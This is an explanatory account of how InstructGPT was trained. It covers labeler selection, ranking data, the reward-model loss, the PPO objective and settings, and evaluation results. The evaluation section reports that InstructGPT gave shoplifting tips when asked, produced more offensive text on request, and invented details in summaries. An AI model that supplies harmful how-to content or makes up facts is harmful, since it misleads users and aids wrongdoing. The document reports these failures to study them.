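OpenAI hired some of the labelers through Upwork, and Scale AI recruited the others. According to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), which Scale published as a write-up of a talk by Ouyang, none of the labelers was a programmer. They generally skipped prompts that required expertise they lacked, but sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in other languages.

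For the summarization project, OpenAI had selected labelers mainly for speed and for agreement with the researchers. Customers' requests could also involve politics, sex or violence, so Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates in four ways:

- **Recognizing sensitive text.** Candidates flagged prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags.
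- **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several responses to each of a set of customers' prompts, and the researchers again looked for 75% agreement with their own judgments.
- **Writing about sensitive subjects.** Candidates wrote demonstrations for prompts that required a nuanced answer. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

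The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers used their own judgment to make the final choice from anonymized records. They included the question about cultural groups because they wanted a team that could recognize offense in many areas, but OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic category.

That aim conflicts somewhat with the agreement tests. A candidate may flag text that the researchers consider harmless because the candidate knows that a phrase in it insults a group none of the researchers belongs to. This counts as a mistake on the flagging test, even though the question about groups was meant to find candidates with that knowledge.

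Ouyang and colleagues kept the labeling team small so that they could communicate closely with full-time labelers. They trained the labelers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, as the summarization team had done.

### Scoring and ranking the responses

If the bear request went into the reward model's dataset, OpenAI's models would have written four to nine stories in response. Most of the responses in this dataset came from supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with PPO.

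The labeler saw the stories one at a time and gave each an overall score from 1 to 7. The labeler also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the story failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. Earlier in the project, the form had also included a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped it because answering it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text.

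On a final page, the labeler ranked all the stories from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between stories of similar quality. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings. They used the scores and yes-or-no answers to help evaluate models, and scoring every story first also meant the labeler had read each one before ranking it.

The researchers changed the labelers' instructions during the project. When producing training data, labelers were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. They could still prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned something high-stakes such as a loan or medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather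 receive from a customer assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about". They did not prioritize these qualities in training because they would have had to decide when a model should refuse a request. When refusal is appropriate varies between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. They left the problem for later work.

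As a result, the labelers judged the finished policy by a different standard from the one the reward model had learned. If someone asked for help with something harmful, the training instructions favored the most helpful response, which the evaluation instructions would usually have put near the bottom. Such requests were probably uncommon, since labelers marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. The lower priority of truthfulness could matter more often, because 19.4% of the prompts required a response that used only information from the user, and an invented detail could make such a response seem more helpful.

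### How many comparisons a ranking contains

A ranking of *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons. The paper gives the range of *K* but not how often labelers ranked four responses and how often nine, so the size of the dataset in comparisons is known only within wide limits:

| Responses in each ranking | Pairs in each ranking | Pairs from 33,207 rankings | Most information in one ranking (bits) |
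|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 498,105 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 28 | 929,796 | 15.3 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 | 18.5 |

The true total is between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. Even the lower figure is about three times the 64,832 comparisons in the summarization project.

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but they are far from independent. If the labeler ranks response A above B and B above C, the ranking also places A above C, even if the labeler never compared those two directly. In a ranking without ties, the eight comparisons between neighbors determine the other 28. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 36 unrelated comparisons could hold up to 36 bits. Nine responses can be ordered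 in only 9! = 362,880 ways, so identifying one order takes log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits.

A ranking provides at most 18.5 bits of information, and it reaches that maximum only if every order was equally likely beforehand. It provides less when some responses are obviously bad, because part of the order is then predictable.

One mistake can also affect many pairs, since a labeler who misreads the best of nine stories and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong. All 36 pairs come from the same prompt about a bear and reflect one person's taste. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, so they changed the training to process all the pairs from a ranking together.

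Ranking still made good use of labelers' time. Comparing nine responses in 36 separate tasks would require 72 readings, while ranking them together requires only nine. At best, the ranking yields about 2 bits per response read, compared with half a bit for an isolated comparison. The real saving is smaller because labelers have to reread some responses while sorting them. But they also read each prompt only once, as in the GPT-2 project.

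### How often labelers agreed

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points). Researchers in the summarization project had agreed about as often on a much narrower task. If all pairs were equally difficult and labelers judged them independently, this rate would mean that each labeler picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, since the chance of two labelers agreeing would then be 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73.

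Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group through the same two companies to test whether other people liked the results. These held-out labelers produced no training data and took no screening test, yet they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), more often than the training labelers did. Screening therefore can't be the main reason the training labelers agreed. The held-out group may have judged easier pairs, since easier pairs had also raised agreement in the summarization project.

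Most comparisons had a single labeler, "for cost reasons", so agreement could be measured only on the minority of pairs that at least two people judged. Suppose 70% of labelers would rank a joke about a religion above a dull alternative and 30% would find it offensive. With one labeler, the dataset records only that the joke won or lost, as it would if everybody agreed. The record can't be used to tell whether a second labeler would have disagreed out of carelessness or because of different values. At 72.6% agreement, a second labeler would have reversed more than a quarter of the comparisons.

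OpenAI's next large labeling project suggests how much extra labeling it would have taken to find out. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which labelers wrote and ranked criticisms of a model's answers, the researchers generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labelers each. On 100 tasks, that means 145 judgments instead of 100, or 45% more labeling. Giving the same tasks to two labelers each would add only 5%.

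### Who the labelers were

Ouyang and colleagues sent the labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey. About half the team, 19 people, replied, so each person accounts for about 5 percentage points in the results. About three quarters were under 35, men and women were nearly equal in number, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Seven other nationalities, including Albanian and Zimbabwean, had one respondent each.

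Of the 19 labelers who replied to the survey, 53% identified as Southeast Asian. This figure probably includes the Bangladeshis, since the published results list no South Asian category. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a critical review of how companies choose the values in their models, describes 53% of the labelers as based in Southeast Asia, but the survey asked about ethnicity and nationality, not where people lived. *Decoding Alignment* also found that OpenAI published no further information of this kind for GPT-4 and later work.

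The same 19 people answered questions about the job. All of them said that the instructions were clear and that they were glad to have done the work. Eighteen found it enjoyable, and six found it repetitive. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and two were neutral. These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who chose to reply to a survey from the organization that was paying them. Dissatisfied labelers may have ignored it or already left.

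### Whose preferences these are

Ouyang and colleagues say the rankings used to train InstructGPT reflect the preferences of a particular group of paid labelers following particular instructions. They do not claim to have trained the model on human values in general.

The researchers wrote those instructions and settled the difficult cases in the chat room, so the rankings also reflect their views and, indirectly, OpenAI's. They told labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedges on simple questions.

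Customers influenced the result by choosing the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the customers were skewed toward the employees' networks. Customers may also want something different from what the users of their products want, and a labeler who sees only the prompt and the responses cannot tell when this happens. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps visitors on its site for as long as possible, which the visitors may not want.

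These influences make it hard to say what role the labelers had. The researchers treated them as extensions of the designers, in Coyne's terms, when they tested candidates for agreement, since those who judged differently were less likely to be hired. They treated them more like representatives of the public when they asked about cultural groups. Forty people can fill the first role well but are too few for the second, and these forty were hired partly for thinking like the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group does not represent everyone whom the models affect.

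The InstructGPT researchers doubt that any process could satisfy everybody, because no single model can match everyone's preferences. One alternative they suggest is a model that different groups can adapt to their own values. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include, and a model adapted to one group could affect people outside it. In its announcement, OpenAI suggests giving more weight to a minority's preferences when a text particularly affects that minority. To do this, OpenAI would need judgments from members of the group. It would often have none, because it had a team of 40 labelers and only one of them judged each comparison.

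### No published labeling bill

Ouyang and colleagues do not report what the labeling cost. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published their paper, asks authors whether they have reported participants' hourly wage and total pay, and the team answered no. They write only that the data and computation together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent to train GPT-3.

Prices from other projects are a poor substitute. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human comparison of two Reddit summaries cost 67 cents, based on 304 words of text and a Google Cloud price of 11 cents per 50 words. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) put its own cost at 10 to 70 cents per pair, with labelers taking from ten seconds to five minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) used $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, dividing another project's reported spending of at least $60,000 by the size of its dataset. It describes this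 figure as the cost of commissioning similar data, not the actual cost of any particular dataset.

Multiplying the lowest of these prices by the fewest possible pairs gives about $20,000 for InstructGPT's training rankings, and multiplying the highest price by the most pairs gives about $1.9 million. The method is also wrong in principle, because the prices are for pairs judged separately, while InstructGPT's labelers produced many pairs with each ranking. In his textbook, Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data takes hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, but he is describing the field in general.

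An estimate based on working time would be more reliable. If we assume each of the 51,000 rankings took ten minutes, the total would be about 8,500 hours, or a little over five weeks of full-time work for each of 40 people. That excludes demonstrations, evaluations and the researchers' own time. The labeling screen included a timer, so OpenAI could presumably calculate the hours, but it has published neither the hours nor the wage.

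## Early 2022: How InstructGPT was trained on the rankings

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters), each starting from the GPT-3 model of that size. Ouyang and colleagues published most of the settings, so readers can follow the training from the demonstrations to the finished policy.

### Imitating the demonstrations

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations twice, with different settings. They used one set of supervised models as a baseline for judging the policies and began training the policies from the other set.

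The baseline models trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the 12,725 training demonstrations. Their validation loss, the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts demonstrations held back from training, got worse after the first epoch. This is usually a reason to stop training, because it normally means that a model is overfitting, or memorizing its examples instead of learning something that carries over to new ones. Yet with more epochs, the models' responses received higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from people.

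The two measures probably conflict because validation loss measures how well a model predicts the exact words that a labeler wrote. A model that has seen each demonstration 16 times concentrates its probability on fewer phrasings, so its loss is high whenever a labeler phrased an equally good answer differently.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose the final supervised models by their reward-model scores, which predicted human preferences better. The labelers' rankings had thus already helped to select the baseline, so the policies' lead over it may slightly understate how much the rankings helped.

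The policies started from models trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The researchers had tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining text. Only the 10% mix stood out, and the choice had little effect on the finished policies. The paper gives no reason for stopping at two epochs. One possibility is that reinforcement learning has to sample varied responses to find better ones, and a model that has memorized its demonstrations produces less varied responses.

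### From language model to reward model

At each token, a GPT-3 network computes a list of a few thousand numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, the researchers replaced this layer with one that converts the list into a single number, and kept the rest of the pretrained network. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, the model's output is the number computed at the final token, when the network has processed the whole prompt and response.

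InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. It started from a GPT-3 model that the team had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of questions and answers. The team chose this starting point largely for historical reasons, and plain GPT-3 or a supervised model worked about as well.

The training minimizes this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

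Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters θ gives to response *y* to prompt *x*. In each pair, $y_w$ is the response that the labeler ranked higher and $y_l$ is the other. The function σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs in a ranking of *K* responses. The formula averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice over all the pairs in the ranking.

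Suppose a labeler ranked four stories about the bear A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 1, 2, 0 and −1. It wrongly scores B above A.

| Labeler's choice | Other story | Difference in score | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | B (2) | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| A (1) | C (0) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A (1) | D (−1) | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
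| B (2) | C (0) | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B (2) | D (−1) | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| C (0) | D (−1) | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |

The penalties add up to 2.24, so the loss is 2.24/6, or 0.37. A model that gave all four stories the same score would have a loss of 0.69. Swapping the scores of A and B would lower the loss to 0.21.

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. For A, those probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Their sum divided by six, the number of pairs, gives an upward push of 0.19. B gets a downward push of 0.09, even though it ranked above two of the other stories, because the pair the model got wrong outweighs the two it got right. C and D get downward pushes of 0.02 and 0.07. The pushes cancel out because only differences between scores matter.

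Dividing by the number of pairs also gives every ranking the same weight. Otherwise, a ranking of nine stories, with its 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

Instead of splitting a ranking into pairs, one could calculate the probability of the whole order by multiplying the chances that A comes first among all four, B among the remaining three, and C among the last two. With the scores above, those chances are 24%, 84% and 73%, so the whole order has a probability of 15%. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge on the true scores as data accumulates, if the scores follow a simple linear formula. Fitting the whole order makes better use of the same data once there is enough of it. InstructGPT's method was therefore sound in principle, though it may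 have got slightly less out of each ranking than it could have.

### Keeping a ranking's pairs together

The reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs because it trained on the same text too often. In a ranking of nine stories, each story belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scattered those pairs through the dataset, so the model trained on the same story up to eight separate times in one epoch, which amounted to several passes over most of the text. Reward models overfit easily on repeated text. Even when the pairs were kept together, a second epoch made this one clearly worse on held-back rankings.

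The solution was to put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch, the group of examples that the program processes before it adjusts the parameters. The network then scores each story once, and the program uses that score in all eight of the story's pairs before making a single adjustment. This considerably improved accuracy on rankings held back from training.

The change also saved computation because the network processed each story once instead of once per pair. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, so the epoch took about 520 adjustments.

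Training for one epoch is still the most common practice, according to Lambert, but it is no longer a strict rule. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested extra epochs on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A second epoch raised accuracy in some configurations, but a third brought no strong benefit in any.

### How well the reward model predicted labelers

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned general preferences or the habits of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups with about equal amounts of data, then trained reward models on four groups at a time, using three random seeds, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% (±0.4 points) of the choices made by labelers in their training set and 69.6% (±0.9 points) of those made by the group left out.

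The loss of about three points is small, so most of what the models learned applied to other labelers too. But the groups left out of training had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the experiment can't show how well a reward model would predict the preferences of people OpenAI would not have hired.

The reward model's accuracy of 72% is better than it sounds, because labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. How much the model could improve depends on how the disagreements are spread across pairs of responses. If every pair is equally hard, a model that always picks the more popular response would be right about 84% of the time. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, even that model would be right only 72.6% of the time, and the actual reward model had almost no room to improve. The highest possible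 accuracy is probably somewhere between these two figures.

Before the next stage, the researchers added a constant to all the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A response with a score of 1.5 is therefore better than a typical demonstration, by the reward model's estimate. If a demonstration for the same prompt scored 0, the predicted chance that a labeler would prefer the response would be 82%.

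### What PPO maximizes

In the last stage, PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize

$$\text{mean}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\ \text{mean}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\ \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here *y* is the policy's own response to prompt *x*, and *z* is a piece of pretraining text. π denotes the policy's probabilities, and π₀ denotes those of the supervised model it started from.

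The first term is the reward model's score. Without it the policy would have no reason to improve on the supervised model.

The second term is the same KL penalty that OpenAI had used with GPT-2, here with a coefficient β of 0.02. Suppose a response scores 1.5 and the logarithm of the probability ratio is 20. The reward is 1.5 − 0.02 × 20 = 1.1. A log-ratio of 20 means that the response has become about 485 million times as likely. Over 100 tokens, that takes an average increase of only 22% in the probability of each token. The log-ratio had averaged 14 and 18 for the final summarization policies.

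If the policy then produces an odd phrasing that scores 1.9 with a log-ratio of 60, the deduction is 1.2 and the reward is only 0.7, so training favors the first response despite its lower score. With this coefficient, an extra point of score offsets an increase of at most 50 in the log-ratio.

The penalty mainly prevents overoptimization. The reward model was trained mostly on responses from supervised models, so it is less reliable on text unlike theirs. Zhu and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this caution. In their setting, a policy trained on the best-fitting scores can fail, while one trained on pessimistic scores, which are lower where the comparisons offer little evidence, does better. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied, since a policy that always wrote the same thing would have moved far from the supervised model.

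When the researchers varied the penalty coefficient, values of around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Labelers gave low scores to policies trained with no penalty and to those trained with a coefficient of 2.

### Why the policy kept training on ordinary text

The third term rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with a coefficient γ of 27.8. The researchers added it because their first policies did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which consist of questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the ability at other tasks that a model loses when it is trained on human feedback. They worried that a high tax would lead people to use the more capable but less aligned model.

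A stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to its starting point, did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising the coefficient in steps up to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and the reward fell sharply. Measuring the distance from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model made little difference.

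A likely reason is that the program computes the KL penalty only on responses to customers' prompts. A policy that stays close to its starting point on requests for stories and ideas can get worse at answering questions about a passage without increasing the penalty. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

A coefficient of 20 or more on the pretraining term was enough to reverse the losses on those two tests for the smallest model, and 27.8 worked well for all three sizes. The two quantities being combined are on different scales, so a coefficient of 27.8 does not mean that predicting ordinary text counts 28 times as much as pleasing labelers. The exact coefficient hardly affected labelers' scores.

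The policy also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text for every response it wrote, which doubled the training time. With only four pieces, its predictions of ordinary text often got worse as training went on. In early experiments with 32, labelers liked the results better, but training took several times as long, so the researchers compromised on eight.

They called the models trained with this term PPO-ptx and the ones without it PPO. The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

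### One round of reinforcement learning

PPO works in rounds. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* writes out the general algorithm, and with InstructGPT's settings a round goes as follows:

1. The program draws 512 customers' prompts at random, and the policy writes a response to each.
2. The reward model scores every finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
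3. A network called the value function estimates how much reward to expect at each point in each response. The program compares these estimates with the reward that actually followed.
4. The program splits the responses into eight groups of 64. For each group, it adjusts the policy to make better-than-expected choices more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely, and adds the adjustment from pretraining text. It also corrects the value function's estimates.
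5. The next round begins with the updated policy and new responses.

The value function provides a baseline for judging whether a reward is high or low for a given prompt. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.8 for the request about the bear, and the story gets 1.1. The story scored 0.3 above the prediction, so training makes its tokens more likely. For a prompt where the policy usually gets 1.4, training makes a response that scores 1.1 less likely. The baseline also helps because the reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts. If all the responses to one prompt score too high by the same amount, the value function can learn to include that amount in its prediction, so it cancels out when the prediction is subtracted from the reward.

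The value function also helps to assign credit within a response. The reward model scores only the finished response, perhaps 200 tokens after the sentence that made the story good. If the expected reward rises from 0.8 to 1.0 during the sentence in which the bear meets the seal, the tokens in that sentence receive credit for the increase. How much better a choice turned out than expected is called its advantage.

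The policy learns from responses that it wrote at the start of the round, but it changes with every adjustment, so the advantages gradually become out of date. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a limit on how far the policy can profit from them. For each token *t*, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

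Here $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 8%. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 5%, clipping does not apply, and training can push it back up.

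Clipping limits how much the policy can change within one round, but it starts afresh in the next, so small changes over 500 rounds could still take the policy far from the supervised model. The KL penalty discourages this drift because it is always based on the policy's distance from the supervised model.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring results on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping with an ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because the policy ended up much worse than random on one task. Those experiments used very small networks and went over each batch several times. Clipping had fewer chances to take effect in InstructGPT, which went over each batch only once, and every ratio was exactly 1 at the first of the eight adjustments in each round.

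The policy wrote 256,000 responses in 500 rounds, answering each of about 31,000 different prompts roughly eight times. Doubling the number of responses when training the smallest model did not help. Its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Four networks, two of them small

During this stage the program has to run four networks. For the largest InstructGPT they were:

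| Network | What it computes | Parameters | Changes during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities for the next token | 175 billion | Yes |
| Frozen reference | The starting model's probabilities, for the KL penalty | 175 billion | No |
| Reward model | One score for a complete response | 6 billion | No |
| Value function | The reward still to be expected from an unfinished response | 6 billion | Yes |

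The policy and the reference begin as identical copies of the supervised model. The value function begins as a copy of the reward model, which already scores good responses above bad ones, so the value function only has to learn to score responses before they are finished. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) follows InstructGPT in starting the value function from the reward model.

A single network could serve as both policy and value function, as in OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with using separate networks and got clearly higher rewards with separate ones. Early in training, updates to the value function can damage a shared network's ability to write. Separate networks take more memory, which is one reason later researchers looked for methods that need fewer networks.

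In the summarization project, the policy, reward model and value function were all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues instead used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all their policies, and a value function of the same size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function. Using a reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, policies trained with the smaller reward model were just as good. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

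This was an early sign that not every part of the pipeline had to be large. Stiennon's results had suggested that larger reward models were worth having. Larger reward models still had lower validation loss, but they did not produce better final policies.

### Settings that had to be found by trial

Many of these numbers came from trial and error, with people judging the results. The researchers compared batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 by human evaluation before choosing 512. They also tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and selected the final policies by labelers' scores. Every run without pretraining text broke down above a certain learning rate. At 175 billion parameters, the researchers could try only two rates.

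The method was hard to reproduce even with the published settings. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) attributes this to small programming choices that can upset training, long training times, and the difficulty of judging whether a model follows instructions well. It uses the summarization task instead, reproduces the finding by Stiennon's team that results improve with model size, and lists more than 20 details that mattered.

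## Early 2022: What InstructGPT achieved and what the computation cost

### Which responses labelers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the finished models on 3,196 prompts from customers whose requests they had not used in training. Labelers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, chosen as the baseline because its quality fell near the middle of the group. They preferred InstructGPT to the baseline about 73% of the time. In a direct comparison with GPT-3, they preferred the largest InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points).

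This test put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written the prompts for a model that follows instructions. The researchers repeated it with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, many of which open a text for the model to continue, and the results barely changed. They also tried to get GPT-3 to follow instructions by putting a prefix with worked examples in front of each prompt. Two of the researchers competed to find the best prefix. Each spent an hour experimenting and entered two, and the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score won. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prefix, but only 71% of the time (±4 points).

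A preference of 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a preference of 71% to a lead of 0.90, so two hours of searching for a prefix closed nearly half the gap.

The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, so the models had learned more than the preferences of the 40 people who labeled the training data.

Public datasets would have been a cheaper source of examples. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0, which present academic language tasks as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The supervised model also beat both easily, though it was trained on only 12,725 demonstrations, because those demonstrations resembled customers' requests. FLAN and T0 are weighted toward tasks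 that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of those requests.

The 73% win rate over the supervised model shows that training on the rankings helped beyond what the demonstrations had achieved. As in the summarization project, though, nobody tested whether spending the same hours writing more demonstrations would have helped as much.

### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

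On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing an article, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. OpenAI's announcement gave slightly different figures, 17.2% and 41.4%, and reported 7.8% for the supervised models. So the improvement came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning undid part of it. This may be because the ranking instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness. Length may also have contributed, since the demonstrations were short and a short answer has less room for made-up information.

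TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, for example that coughing can stop a heart attack. The share of answers scored automatically as both true and informative rose from 25% for the largest GPT-3 to 69% for the largest InstructGPT. Human judges found a much smaller gain, and Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores were too generous.

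InstructGPT also sometimes treated false premises as true. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that there was no clear answer and then offered several theories, including that a sock might provide a new sensory experience. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

Whether InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instructions. The researchers had models complete sentences, some of them offensive, and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. With no instruction, the largest GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT scored about the same (0.231 and 0.234). When the prompt asked for a respectful completion, InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 0.233. When it asked for a maximally biased and offensive one, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285.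 InstructGPT was also better at following harmful instructions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave tips, while GPT-3 responded with a list of similar questions.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests that use pairs of sentences. In one pair, a mechanic calls to say that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. A model that assigns equal probability to both versions gets the maximum score of 1 bit, and one that splits its probability 80 to 20 gets 0.72. On the pairs about occupations, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. When the models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696 and GPT-3's rose to 0.796. The measure is crude because it penalizes any strong preference, even one that goes against the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the direction of the bias, but they did find that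 the instructed models were more certain of their choices.

### The alignment tax

Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning was meant to preserve GPT-3's other abilities. The table gives scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four public tests in which each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | Policy without pretraining text, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
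|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

When trained without pretraining text, the largest policy lost about a third of its translation score and a quarter of its SQuAD score. Mixing that text into training fully restored the SQuAD score, raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and recovered about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 by 15 points on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

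Adding pretraining text helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In this setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the policy without pretraining text 13.1, and InstructGPT 15.2. The supervised baseline, which was trained on demonstrations but not rankings, scored 15.8. This suggests that training on demonstrations caused much of the drop, before reinforcement learning began. The policies started from a different set of supervised models, though, so the evidence is indirect.

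Some alignment tax remains in current models. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) ran one question-answering system on four pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and found that the base model can still be better at recalling facts. This loss comes from instruction tuning as a whole, which includes more than training on comparisons.

### The small model that beat the large one

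In the best-known result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had its prefix. The ranking is based on how often each model beat the common opponent.

Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 on one set of prompts, but this doesn't mean that the small model was as capable. In the table above, it scores 11 to 23 points below the large GPT-3 on every test. Human judges also found it slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model of its own size, which was not the case for any other InstructGPT model. The small model won largely because it attempted the task. A labeler who asks for a story and gets a list of other story requests will prefer almost any story, even one from a much weaker model.

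*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated that GPT-3 would have needed more than 3,900 times as much pretraining computation to please labelers as much as InstructGPT did. On standard language tests, it found little or no gain. The 3,900 figure is a loose estimate, because the GPT-3 models of these sizes differ in computation by a factor of only about 130, but the gain was still much larger in labelers' preferences than in test scores.

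Training the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model also required a reward model with 6 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that pretraining a GPT-3 model of about that size took 139 petaflop/s-days. That is five times the computation used to pretrain the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Less than 2% of GPT-3's computation

Ouyang and colleagues argue that the cost of training on human feedback is modest compared with pretraining. They report the computation for the largest models:

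| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text | 60 | 1.65% |

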